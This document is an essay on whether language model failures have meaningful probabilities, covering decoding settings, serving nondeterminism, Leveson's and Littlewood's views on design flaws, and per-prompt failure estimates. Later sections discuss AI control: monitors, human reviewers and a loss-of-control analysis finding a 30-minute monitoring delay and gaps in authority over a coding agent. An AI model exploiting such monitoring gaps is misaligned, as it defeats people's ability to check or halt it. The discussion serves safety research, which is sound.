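# Whether random sampling gives language model failures meaningful probabilities

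## How a language model draws its output, and three meanings of probability

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Most services that run such models add random selection, so the same model can answer the same question differently each time. Usually only the wording differs, but occasionally the model refuses a harmful request the first time and helps the second. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) recorded a harmful request that one model refused in three runs out of twenty and answered fully in eight. The same weights, the billions of numbers fixed by training, produced both the refusals and the harmful answers. Nothing in the model wears out or breaks between runs, as it might in a valve or a light bulb, although it seems natural to say that the model has a failure rate as they do.

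Safety engineers argued about failure rates long before language models existed. Their conventional method, probabilistic risk assessment, assigns a probability to each component's failure and combines these probabilities to estimate the chance of an accident. For instance, if two pumps each fail once in a thousand demands, and they fail independently, both will fail on about one demand in a million.

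Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed a rival theory called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which she explains in *Engineering a Safer World*. STAMP traces accidents to inadequate control of a whole system, including its people and organisations. Leveson writes in the *STPA Handbook* that components can interact unsafely even when none of them has failed. She also holds that a design flaw, a fault present from the start because of how people specified or built the system, has no failure rate.

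The dispute matters in practice because some proposals for governing advanced AI include numeric risk tolerances, which are limits on the probability of a given harm, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. A developer can show that a model stays within such a limit only if the probability refers to something and someone can estimate it. This section starts with the mechanism that makes a language model's outputs vary.

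### From scores to text

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its prompt is everything it receives before it answers, such as instructions, earlier turns of a conversation and results from tools. The model uses the prompt to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the prompt "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. Softmax converts scores of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" into probabilities of 44%, 33%, 15% and 8%. The software then picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the computation on the longer text until the model produces a token that marks the end.

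A language model computes its list of probabilities by ordinary arithmetic. Randomness enters when the software picks a token from that list, a step engineers call decoding. The operator's choices about this step are the decoding settings. In the simplest random method, the software draws each token with exactly the probability the model assigns to it, which Jurafsky and Martin compare to rolling a die. This works poorly in practice because the list contains so many odd, very unlikely tokens that together they come up often enough to spoil sentences. Greedy decoding, at the other extreme, always takes the token with the highest probability. It tends to produce generic, repetitive text, and most services use something in between.

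Temperature is the usual adjustment. The software divides every score by a number τ before it applies softmax, which gives token *i* the probability

P(*i*) = exp(*u*ᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(*u*ⱼ / τ)

where *u*ᵢ is the score of token *i* and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A τ below 1 widens the gaps between scores and so favours the leading tokens, while a τ above 1 narrows them. In the textbook's example "all" climbs from 44% to 59% when τ is 0.5 and to 95% when τ is 0.1. At a τ of 10 the four words are nearly level. As τ approaches zero the result approaches greedy decoding, which is why engineers also call greedy decoding "temperature zero".

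Top-p truncation ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the shortest list from the top whose probabilities add up to at least *p*, discards the others and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. A discarded token cannot appear at that point, however many times someone runs the prompt.

The random numbers used to sample a language model's output come from a pseudo-random generator, a program that takes a starting number, the seed, and computes from it a long stream of numbers that look random. The same seed always yields the same stream. In principle, anyone who fixes the seed, the prompt, the weights and the decoding settings should therefore get the same text every time.

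### One set of weights, several failure rates

Suppose that a harmful request leaves only two possible first tokens, "refuse" and "comply", and that the first token determines the rest of the answer. Compliance counts as the failure because it meets a stated definition of unwanted behaviour. Suppose also that, after training, "refuse" scores 4 higher than "comply". With two tokens, the softmax formula depends only on the gap between their scores, so the probability of compliance at temperature τ is 1 / (1 + exp(4/τ)). The right-hand column of the table gives this probability for a second model, in which "comply" scores 4 higher.

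| Decoding settings | Compliance when "refuse" leads by 4 | Compliance when "comply" leads by 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.03% | 99.97% |
| Temperature 1 | 1.8% | 98.2% |
| Temperature 2 | 11.9% | 88.1% |
| Temperature 1, top-p of 0.95 | 0% | 100% |
| Greedy decoding | 0% | 100% |

A thousand runs of the first model would contain about 18 harmful answers at temperature 1 and about 119 at temperature 2. At temperature 0.5 there would most likely be none, since a harmful answer occurs on average once in about three thousand runs. At temperature 1, a top-p of 0.95 removes the harmful answers because "refuse" alone holds 98.2% of the probability, which exceeds the 95% threshold. But at temperature 2, "refuse" holds only 88.1%, so the same top-p setting keeps both tokens and the model complies 11.9% of the time.

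With the gap reversed, greedy decoding always fails. It removes variation, but it removes failures only if the most probable token is correct. A higher temperature would make the second model fail slightly less often.

So an operator can multiply a failure rate more than sixfold, or reduce it to zero, by changing only the decoding settings. A failure rate reported without those settings is incomplete, like a boiling point reported without a pressure. Customers of a commercial service do not always control the settings. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), a request to Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Sonnet 5 returns an error if it sets temperature or top-p to anything but the default. Outside testers can therefore measure the failure rates of these models only at the company's settings. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can choose the settings,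 so a rate measured at the developer's settings may not apply to that person's copy.

Real answers run to hundreds or thousands of tokens, and the first token seldom determines the outcome. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it. Small risks can therefore add up. If answers have a hundred points at which they could turn harmful, and the probability of turning harmful at each point is 0.1%, given that the answer hasn't already done so, then about 9.5% of answers will turn harmful.

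### Randomness that nobody chose

On a shared server, neither greedy decoding nor sampling with a fixed seed reliably returns the same text every time, though in principle both should. Willison (2025), in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, describes the puzzle over fixed seeds as a very common question about language models. The usual explanation was that graphics chips run many calculations at once, that these finish in an unpredictable order, and that the order affects the rounding. In September 2025, Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the article Willison was commenting on, gave a better explanation.

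The variation still starts with rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting first gives 0.1. When a model produces text, the order depends on how many requests the server is handling together, because the software divides up its sums differently for large and small batches. It does not depend on which calculation finishes first. The same batch of requests would therefore always give the same results, but a user who sends a single request cannot see or control the rest of the batch, so the results vary for no reason visible to that user.

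The resulting differences in the scores are tiny. They have no effect when "refuse" leads by 4, but they can swap the order of two tokens that nearly tie. The model then generates every later token from a different text.

Thinking Machines measured the effect by sending the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" a thousand times, at temperature zero, to a large open model from the Qwen family. The completions included 80 distinct texts, the most common occurring 78 times. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the statement that Feynman was born on May 11, 1918. At the next token, 992 completions continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The laboratory then replaced the relevant parts of the software with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch, and all thousand completions were identical.

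If "New York City" had been a harmful answer, a tester might have reported a failure rate of 0.8%. That figure would have reflected the load on one server during one test as much as it reflected the model, and it could differ on a busier day. After the repair, the rate for this prompt would be either zero or 100%. The repair also slows the service. In a separate trial with a smaller model, the standard software took 26 seconds to serve a thousand requests, and the better of two repaired versions took 42. Operators who skip the repair are in effect accepting this variation in exchange for faster service.

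### Frequency, chance and credence

A figure such as 1.8% can mean several things. One is a long-run frequency, which is the share of trials that end in a given outcome when someone repeats the trial very many times. A coin that lands heads 5,030 times in 10,000 tosses has shown a frequency of heads of 50.3%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) describes the problems with treating probability as only a frequency. A fair coin can land heads nine times out of ten, and a coin tossed only once has a frequency of heads of 0 or 1 whatever its bias. Probability could instead be the value that the share would approach in an endless series of trials, but nobody observes an endless series.

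Frequencies also depend on which trials one counts together. The share of people who live to 80 differs among men, non-smokers and philosophy professors, and a person may belong to all three groups.

For language models, choosing what to count is harder than getting enough trials, since a prompt can easily be rerun ten thousand times. A model can have one failure frequency on a single prompt, another on a test set of harmful prompts, and a third across everything its users send in a month.

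Chance is a physical tendency of a set-up to produce an outcome. A fair die has one chance in six of landing on three, even if it is only ever thrown once. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce located this tendency in the die and compared it to a person's habit. Karl Popper attributed it to the whole arrangement for throwing. The two-token example fits Popper's description better, because changing the temperature setting raised the chance of compliance from 1.8% to 11.9% while the weights stayed the same. Strictly, then, the chance of failing on a prompt belongs to the weights, the prompt, the decoding settings and the serving software together, rather than to the model alone.

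The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness* counts it as a commonplace about chance that trials with the same set-up have the same chances. This principle lets us use an observed frequency as evidence for a chance, and it is why the Feynman result is hard to generalize from one server to another. The entry also argues that whether an event happened by chance depends on the process that produced it. A coin can show heads because somebody tossed it or because somebody placed it heads up. Likewise, a harmful answer may be a rare draw at temperature 1 or the inevitable result of greedy decoding in a model that ranks compliance first. The transcript would look the same in both cases, but repeating the run would distinguish them.

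A pseudo-random generator is deterministic, and philosophers disagree about whether a deterministic process leaves room for chance. David Lewis held that chances strictly between 0 and 1 are incompatible with determinism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Barry Loewer replied that a deterministic theory can still attach probabilities to a process's starting conditions. A seed is a starting condition in this sense. If the operator draws a fresh seed for every request, regardless of the request's content, the outputs should show the frequencies that the softmax formula predicts, much as a die shows stable frequencies although its tumbling also obeys mechanical laws. Estimating a failure rate therefore requires that the seeds vary, but it doesn't require settling the philosophical dispute. If an operator used one seed for every request, on software free of batch effects,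 a given prompt would get the same answer each time, and the 1.8% would no longer describe any series of runs of that prompt.

Credence is a person's degree of belief. A historian may be 70% confident that a lost letter once existed, although the letter either existed or did not and nothing about the case repeats. Under a principle of Lewis's, someone who knows the chance of an outcome, and has no better information, should have a credence equal to that chance. A user who knows only the settings should therefore be 1.8% confident that the next answer will be harmful. An engineer who has already run the same prompt with the same seed on the same repaired software has better information and knows which answer is coming, so 1.8% would be the wrong credence for that engineer.

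People can hold a credence about anything, including whether a model has a hidden flaw that no test has found, so credence is a poor test of whether language model failures are a special case. If a number were meaningful just because an expert was willing to state it, every design flaw in a bridge or aircraft would have a meaningful probability too, and random sampling would add nothing. The dispute is therefore about frequency and chance, specifically whether the failure occurs at some rate in a repeatable set-up and whether anyone can find out what that rate is.

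A disposition is a stable tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions. The standard example, which opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), is a glass that would shatter if struck. The glass has this disposition even if nothing ever strikes it. Training leaves dispositions in a language model's weights, and the condition that brings out a disposition is called its trigger.

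Philosophers disagree about how to describe a glass wrapped in packing material. Some say it is still disposed to break when struck, and the packing only hides this. Others say it is disposed to break when struck without packing. Top-p truncation in the two-token example works like the packing: "comply" keeps its score inside the model, and the harmful answer becomes possible again as soon as an operator loosens the setting. The second description is safer for engineering because it includes all the conditions in the trigger, including the decoding settings. But even a complete description of the trigger leaves out how often it will occur. For example, a cupboard of identical glasses may lose one a year in a quiet house and one a week in a restaurant.

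## Do design flaws have failure rates? Leveson's argument and the reply from software reliability

Leveson argues against giving design flaws a probability by citing accidents in which the equipment worked as designed. *Engineering a Safer World* describes one in an Air Force system where an operator could open a relief valve if the pressure rose too high, and a backup valve if the first one stuck. The operator would open the backup only after learning that the first valve had stayed shut, so safety depended on the lights that showed the first valve's position.

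One day the operator commanded the first valve to open. Both of its lights came on, so the operator left the backup alone. But the first valve had not moved, and there was an explosion. Investigators found that the circuit behind the lights detected only whether power had reached the valve, not whether it had opened. A similar flaw contributed to the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where an indicator showed that a discharge valve had been ordered to close, but the valve was stuck open.

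Analysts had already done an extensive probabilistic risk assessment of the relief system. They correctly judged that the two valves were unlikely to fail together, but they left out the wiring. Leveson writes that the probability of the wiring error "was not quantifiable", and that anyone who had noticed the error should have corrected it instead of estimating its probability.

"Not quantifiable" could apply to the chance that the design contains an unnoticed mistake, or to how often a known mistake will cause an explosion. Before the explosion nobody had noticed the wiring, so the analysts could only have estimated the chance that they had missed something, and their estimate would have been a credence with no series of trials behind it. The frequency is easy to work out once somebody knows about the wiring. Suppose each valve sticks on one demand in a thousand, the two stick independently,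 and the operator always trusts the lights. The assessment would then predict an explosion on one demand in a million, when both valves stick. With the faulty wiring the operator never opens the backup, so there is an explosion whenever the first valve sticks, which is on one demand in a thousand.

The wiring error therefore had an accident rate, although no wire broke. Leveson's advice still makes sense here, because an engineer who can do this calculation knows enough to rewire the lights. The advice is harder to apply to a known flaw that engineers cannot remove, and language models have many such flaws.

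### Five premises

Leveson's 2019 article *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA* makes similar criticisms of the risk matrix, a grid on which engineers rank hazards by severity and likelihood. (STPA is a hazard analysis method that Leveson built on STAMP.) The book and the article together contain five premises, which are better considered separately because some could be true even if others are false.

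1. Design does not wear out, so nothing random happens in it. A valve that sticks after ten years has changed, whereas a wiring error is there from the first day. Leveson describes software as "pure design" and concludes that duplicate copies give no protection against its errors. Her example is the official risk assessment of an upgraded Black Hawk helicopter. The analysts rated the loss of flight information from the pilots' displays as catastrophic but improbable, because the hardware had duplicates and the programmers had followed a rigorous process. Duplicates help when one unit breaks at random, but not when every unit contains the same mistake.

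2. Nobody has the data. Engineers know how often standard valves stick because they have kept records for years. Those records are a poor guide to a new design, and people usually commission a new system because the old ones no longer suffice. Analysts then leave design errors out of the calculation or make up a number for them. Leveson likens the resulting attention to hardware breakdowns to the joke about a drunk who looks for his wallet under a streetlight because the light is better there.

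3. Use and surroundings change. Even if nobody alters the design, people will use it differently in later years, and Leveson holds that systems tend to drift towards higher risk. A record of safe operation may describe conditions that no longer exist.

4. A component's failure rate is not the system's accident risk. The Black Hawk has an auxiliary generator that helps to keep its rotor blades free of ice when a main generator stops. The official assessment covered damage that could disable the auxiliary generator. Analysts using STPA noticed that the crew might also fail to switch on a generator in perfect working order.

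5. Engineers should fix a known flaw, not measure it. If they understood a design flaw well enough to measure it, Leveson writes in *Engineering a Safer World*, "it would be better to fix them than to try to measure them".

Only the claim that design does not wear out depends on the equipment being deterministic. If the designers of the relief system had connected the lights to a random number generator, so that the lights gave a false reading for one stuck valve in ten, the lights would fail at random without wearing out. But records from older systems would still be no guide to how often the lights failed, operators could still change how they used the valve, and the rate of false readings would still differ from the rate of explosions. An engineer who discovered the random number generator should still remove it.

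Random sampling in a language model therefore answers at most one of Leveson's five premises. Language models do weaken the claim that nobody has the data, but that is because they are easy to run many times, as ordinary deterministic programs are, and not because they sample randomly. A tester can send a model thousands of requests in an afternoon, whereas nobody would risk thousands of explosions to measure how often a relief system fails.

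### Littlewood's argument from random inputs

Some engineers argue that ordinary software can have a failure rate even though it is deterministic. Bev Littlewood, a professor of software engineering at City University London, published a first paper on the subject in 1973 and was still defending the idea more than forty years later on a mailing list for safety engineers. *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)* (Littlewood, 2015) repeats a passage written about thirty years earlier, which goes roughly as follows.

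Software failures are systematic, which means that a program that fails in certain circumstances will fail every time those exact circumstances recur. But nobody knows in advance when the program will next receive an input that makes it fail, so failures arrive unpredictably even though the program's response to each input is fixed. Such a sequence of events is called a stochastic process and is described with probabilities. Littlewood concludes that engineers can apply many of their usual measures of hardware reliability to software. For a system that runs all the time, such as a reactor's control system, they can use a failure rate per hour. For a system that acts only when called on, such as a reactor's emergency shutdown system, they can use the probability of failure on demand, which is the share of those calls on which the system would fail.

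Written as a formula, the probability of failure on demand is

Σₓ *q*(*x*) *f*(*x*)

where *q*(*x*) is the share of demands that present the program with input *x*, and *f*(*x*) is 1 if the program fails on that input and 0 if it does not. The programmers determine *f*, and the place where the program runs determines *q*.

Suppose two power plants install the same shutdown program, which fails whenever two particular sensor readings arrive in the wrong order. This happens on 1 demand in 10,000 in the first plant and on 1 in 100 in the second, which has older sensors. The same program's probability of failure on demand is therefore a hundred times higher in the second plant. In 100 independent demands, the chance of at least one failed shutdown is about 1% in the first plant and about 63% in the second. An analyst who pooled equal numbers of demands from both plants would report about 1 failure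 in 200, which is about fifty times the true rate for the first plant and half the true rate for the second.

These figures are ordinary frequencies that anyone could check by counting. The flaw is purely in the design, and repairing it would bring the rate to zero in both plants. So a deterministic design flaw can have a failure rate as long as the inputs arrive in a reasonably stable mix, but no single rate holds everywhere.

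This argument applies to language models with one small change to the formula. Because the software draws each token at random, *f*(*x*) can take any value between 0 and 1. Another option is to treat the seed as part of the input. On software free of batch effects, the model then always fails on certain combinations of prompt and seed, just as Littlewood's program always fails on certain inputs. The seed is another unpredictable input, but a useful one because the operator controls how it varies, which nobody can do for what users type.

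### Is only the world random?

Littlewood was writing on the mailing list because of a quarrel over a paper written with Peter Ladkin. The paper was meant to tidy up an annex of IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems. The annex explains how to estimate the failure probability of existing software from its record. The paper set off what Littlewood called a tsunami of messages, several from engineers who thought that nobody should calculate such a probability.

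One of these engineers was Nick Tudor, a consultant on safety-critical software. Littlewood had admitted that a program always fails in the same circumstances. Tudor argued that the program therefore either works in its context of use or doesn't, and that an irregular pattern of failures shows only that the world is messy. Tudor also thought the idea had cost industry and taxpayers money once it entered the standards, and that it was holding back the British nuclear sector. In an earlier message, Tudor had written that the environment is random, not the software. Littlewood replied that this was the point, because software that encounters its faults at random also fails at random.

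Tudor and Littlewood agreed that the program's responses are fixed and its inputs are unpredictable, but disagreed over whether to call the result random failure of the software. The answer makes no difference to the owner of the second power plant, because the shutdown program fails on 1 demand in 100 either way. Tudor's statement that a program either works or doesn't is less informative than a failure rate, because it doesn't distinguish between the two plants. Littlewood pointed out that society asks how reliable and how safe a system is, and that knowing its engineers are competent doesn't answer those questions. Still, Tudor's way of speaking guards against a real mistake, because a manufacturer who printed "fails once in 10,000 demands" on the program's box would badly mislead the second plant's owner.

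Part of the disagreement is about the word "failure". The Entropic Thoughts blog post *Software Never Fails* defines a failure as an event in which a component that used to do its job stops doing it. By this definition a bulging capacitor has failed, but a program with a bug has not, because it never did its job properly. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) follows the usual terminology of dependable computing, in which a system fails whenever it departs from specified or expected behaviour, and a design mistake is one of the faults that cause failures. Software often fails in this second sense. The second definition suits language models better, since users care whether an answer was harmful, not whether the model used to be in better condition.

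The blog includes a language model among ten examples of software that worked as built. When asked for a list of ten software accidents, the model named the trading firm Knight Capital twice. The blog argues that this was not a random failure, because unreliability is part of the model's architecture. That is true of the tendency to repeat items, but the repetitions can still have a frequency, and they do if the model repeats an item in only some runs of the prompt.

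Seven years after the exchange, Tudor and a co-author raised better objections in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022), a paper for the Safety-Critical Systems Club. They accept that each run of a program either succeeds or fails, but they dispute the assumption that the probability of success is the same on every run, as it is for a coin with a fixed bias. In one example, a program adds 1 to a counter each time it runs. The counter can hold no number above 65,535, after which it returns to zero and the program gives a wrong answer. A tester could watch 65,535 correct runs in a row and grow very confident just before the program failed. In another example, a program mishandles 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would run for 35,040 hours without a fault and then fail on 29 February 2020.

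Both programs have a long-run frequency of failure. The counter program fails on exactly one run in 65,536, and the calendar program fails on about one day in 1,461. But their runs are not independent. Failures come at fixed intervals, so someone who knows the counter's current value can predict the next run with certainty, and someone who tests only freshly started copies will never see a failure. The examples show that a tester can estimate a failure frequency very badly even when one exists. They support Leveson's premises about missing data and changing conditions, but not the premise that design does not wear out.

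The paper gives other examples of the same problem. Running a million copies of a program for an hour each gives a million hours of experience but does not show that any copy will last two hours. The Ariane 5 rocket was lost after flight conditions changed from those of the Ariane 4. Microsoft Excel 97 contained a hidden flight simulator that opened after an obscure series of keystrokes and clicks. A malicious programmer could hide something worse in the same way, and years of normal use would not reveal it.

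The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Littlewood had written that the simple models are plausible for many systems but clearly do not apply to all, and that users must justify the assumptions for their own case. Daniels and Tudor concede that the assumption of constant probability might hold for a software interlock with no state. An interlock is a device that blocks an unsafe action, such as opening a machine's door while the blades turn. A program has state if it keeps something from one run to the next, as the counter program does. The writers of technical standards also disagree. IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, while the committee behind the aviation standard DO-178C wrote that the available methods for predicting software reliability did not deserve confidence.

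A language model resembles the interlock in that its weights stay the same from request to request, and anything it appears to remember from earlier in a conversation is in the prompt. If separate users send unrelated requests in a stable mix, each request has the same overall probability of a bad answer. The resemblance is weaker for an agent, a model that works through a long task by taking actions and reading the results. An agent may write notes or change files that become part of its later prompts, so one bad step can make another more likely. An agent's failure rate per task can still be meaningful even when its failure rate per step is not.

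Leveson's own proposal in the risk-matrix article also fits badly with the idea that design flaws have no likelihood. She suggests filling in the matrix's likelihood column according to the strength of the controls against each cause of a hazard. Causes that designers can eliminate score best, followed by causes whose occurrence the design can reduce, then causes that the system can detect and handle. Causes that only training and procedures address score worst. Leveson acknowledges that this assumes the controls affect how likely the hazard is. That assumption makes sense only if hazards that arise from design can be more or less likely. Her main objection is to the numbers that analysts calculate from hardware records, and Littlewood's argument does not refute it.

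### Treating a learned model as an untrusted part

For conventional programs, Daniels and Tudor would replace statistics with formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving that a program meets its specification before anyone runs it. In a 2018 trial on automotive software, researchers planted 48 errors, and three independent reviewers using different methods each found all of them. The reviewer using a formal tool, made by Tudor's company, also found a 49th error that nobody had planted, and finished 60% to 80% faster.

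Nobody can yet do the same for a large language model, because nobody has a precise specification of a good answer or a detailed account of how the weights produce one. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), who have spent decades on the safety of computer systems in aircraft and power plants, conclude that engineers cannot rely on keeping faults out of such a component. They recommend treating machine-learned components as "untrusted black boxes" and checking them from outside while they run. They argue that training a language model to suppress bad outputs will always be imperfect because the model contains "huge numbers of individually rare defects".

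They borrow from both sides of the older dispute. Like Leveson, they distinguish the failure of a component from the failure of a system, in which parts that each meet their requirements combine to cause harm. Daniels and Tudor give the example of an Airbus A320 that overran the runway at Warsaw in 1993. Its software was required to allow the ground spoilers and reverse thrust, which slow the aircraft, only when both main landing gear legs registered weight. The software met this requirement and so delayed the braking. No component's failure rate would have predicted the accident, because the mistake was in the requirement.

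Machine-learned components can be involved in accidents of both kinds at once. In Arizona in 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the car's sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. They classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle, an unknown object and something else, and the software that combined their reports kept switching between these labels. As a result, the object tracker never determined where she was going. Testers could usefully have measured how often each sensor's software mislabelled pedestrians, but those rates would not have shown them that a series of changing labels would cause the tracker to fail.

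Littlewood, Bloomfield and Rushby accept that statistical testing can support modest claims about an AI component if it meets strict conditions. Testers must select tests at random from the situations the system will meet, have a correct way to judge each result, and run enough tests. They also need grounds for believing that the future will resemble the past. The usual AI benchmarks do not meet these conditions, since their designers seldom draw the questions from real use. Testing alone would take far too long to establish the very low failure rates that aviation requires, even if it met these conditions.

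Several recent studies apply Leveson's methods to AI. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) uses STPA to examine an AI system together with the people and processes around it, and *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) finds that the method can identify causes of harm that less structured analysis may miss. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest explanation of why such an analysis might leave out probabilities. It studies a generic AI company that uses a coding agent on its own software, and defines "loss of control" as people no longer being able to reliably check, reverse or halt the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

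Carlucci and colleagues considered a quantitative model that would split the path to disaster into steps and give each one a probability. They set it aside because there is no established way to divide loss of control into such steps, no catastrophic case has occurred from which to estimate a rate, and tests of a model's inclination to misbehave are still immature. These reasons are Leveson's premises about missing data and about the gap between a component and a system. They don't depend on whether the model is deterministic, so they would apply equally to an agent that used greedy decoding.

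The team looked instead for gaps in the company's controls, working from safety frameworks, regulation and other public material. The monitoring they modelled could take 30 minutes to react, long enough for an agent to do a great deal of damage. In the public documents, they found someone with authority to expand an agent's deployment, but nobody with authority to cut it back and no account of who writes the access rules that the security software enforces. The company can close each of these gaps without knowing how often the model misbehaves. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts would probably draw up a different list, and that a control missing from public documents may exist inside a company. Their study shows that the method finds specific things to fix, but not how much safer a company would be after fixing them.

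### Fixing a flaw that nobody can locate

The advice to fix a flaw instead of measuring it suits the relief valve because the flaw is in one place and a repair removes it. An engineer can find the faulty circuit, connect the lights to a position sensor and confirm the repair by inspection.

A language model has no such circuit for an engineer to rewire. If a model sometimes helps with harmful requests, the cause lies somewhere in its billions of weights. Researchers can link some groups of artificial neurons to particular concepts, but they are far from being able to remove one unwanted behaviour without affecting others. The developer can train the model further, which will usually make harmful answers rarer without eliminating them, and may change other behaviour as well. To find out whether the training worked, the developer has to count harmful answers before and after it.

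Leveson assumed that anyone who can measure a design flaw must understand it. This was true of the relief valve, because an analyst could calculate the accident rate only by tracing the circuit. But a tester can measure a language model's failure rate by counting bad answers, without knowing what causes them. The tester may therefore be unable to fix the flaw, which considerably weakens the case for always choosing the repair.

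A systems theorist can reply that the developer is looking for the flaw in the wrong place. In *A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering*, Leveson (2024) urges engineers to shift their effort from making components more reliable to enforcing limits on what the whole system does. Suppose a company gives an AI agent full control of its customer database. The company can easily identify its decision to let the agent delete records without a check, and can reverse that decision today, even if it is impossible to find the weights that would lead the agent to delete the wrong records. On this view, the design flaw is the connection between an unreliable component and something valuable, which engineers can find and repair as they could the wiring of the lights.

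Leveson's ranking of controls applies here with little change. The company's best option is to withdraw the agent's permission to delete anything. Failing that, it could limit how many records the agent can touch in a day, or keep backups and set an alarm for unusual deletions. An instruction in the prompt to be careful is most like training and procedures, so it ranks last. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) take a similar view of developers who rely on further training to make a model safe, comparing this to a fox guarding a henhouse. They argue that if engineers can give only weak assurance for a component, some other part of the system must compensate.

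How far this removes the need for a failure rate depends on the guard. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an unmanned aircraft that an AI system flies inside a fixed block of airspace. If the aircraft reaches the boundary, a conventional navigation system, which engineers can check thoroughly, takes over. The aircraft then stays inside whether the AI system steers it to the boundary once a year or once an hour. The AI system's failure rate affects how useful the aircraft is but hardly affects whether it leaves the airspace.

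Most guards are less complete. Suppose the agent proposes a harmful deletion in 1 task out of 1,000, and a human reviewer must approve every deletion but misses 1 harmful one in 20. At 10,000 tasks a month, the reviewer sees ten harmful proposals and lets one through every two months on average. If a new version of the model makes harmful proposals in 1 task out of 100, and the reviewer still misses the same share, five will get through each month with the same controls. Carlucci and colleagues identify the limited capacity of human reviewers as a weakness when agents produce code quickly, so a busier reviewer might well miss a larger share. Here the company needs to know the model's failure rate, and the approval requirement makes that rate more useful because the company can combine it with the reviewer's miss rate to estimate actual losses.

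Layered safety systems create the same need. Bloomfield and Rushby describe nuclear plants in which one system runs the reactor, a second intervenes to keep it within safe limits, and a third shuts it down if it exceeds them. Only the shutdown system has to meet the strictest standard. But each shutdown is expensive and disruptive, so the operator has good reason to care how often the first two systems fail to keep the reactor within safe limits. Each such failure is a demand on the shutdown system in Littlewood's sense, and the shutdown system has its own probability of failing on that demand.

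The systems theorist's answer works best when the harm depends on a specific action that simple software can check, such as making a payment, deleting data or crossing an airspace boundary. It is weaker when the text itself does the harm, as when a model gives bad medical advice or explains how to make a weapon. No simple rule separates good answers from bad ones, so the checker has to interpret language, and in practice it will often be another AI model. Bloomfield and Rushby say that such a checker should differ from the system it monitors and be demonstrably more reliable. Demonstrating this requires measuring how often each of them fails.

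## The probability of failure on one fixed prompt

The simplest failure rate to measure belongs to a single prompt. A tester sends a model the same prompt many times, with the same decoding settings, and counts the share of answers that are failures. The per-prompt failure probability, p(*x*), is the value that this share approaches as the runs continue. As a formula,

p(*x*) = Σₐ P(*a* | *x*) *h*(*x*, *a*)

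where the sum runs over every answer *a* that the model could write, P(*a* | *x*) is the probability that it writes *a* in reply to prompt *x*, and *h*(*x*, *a*) is 1 if that answer counts as a failure and 0 if it does not. In the two-token example, with "refuse" 4 points ahead at temperature 1, p(*x*) is 1.8%. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, define the risk of a harmful answer in the same way.

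The value of p(*x*) depends on the judge, *h*. People seldom read thousands of answers, so testers usually have another language model classify them. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) compares twelve wordings of the instructions to one judge model. The measured rate of harmful answers from DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending on the wording. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three judge models rate 141 answers to safety prompts. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and their disagreements about particular answers for another 16.7%. A reported value of p(*x*) is therefore incomplete unless it specifies both the judge and the decoding settings.

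### A set-up that repeats

With the judge and the settings fixed, p(*x*) is about as clear a case of a frequency as engineering offers. A language model keeps nothing from one run to the next, so each run with a fresh seed is a new trial with the same chance of failure, unlike a run of Daniels and Tudor's counter program. By contrast, testing a valve a thousand times wears it, and a person who hears a question twice remembers the first time. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) similarly notes that people cannot completely forget their earlier thoughts and that doctors cannot undo a treatment to try it again.

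The estimate also converges at a known rate. After *n* independent runs, its standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true value, is the square root of p(1 − p)/*n*. If the true probability p is 1.8%, the standard error is 1.3 percentage points after 100 runs and 0.13 after 10,000. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, found that estimates changed little after 20 to 50 runs per prompt. But those failures occurred in several per cent of answers, and 50 runs would usually miss a failure that happens once in 10,000.

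Broadwater acknowledges that treating the runs as independent is an approximation. Runs on the same server at the same moment may share batch effects, which would make the true error larger than the formula gives. A tester can reduce the problem by spreading the runs over different times and machines.

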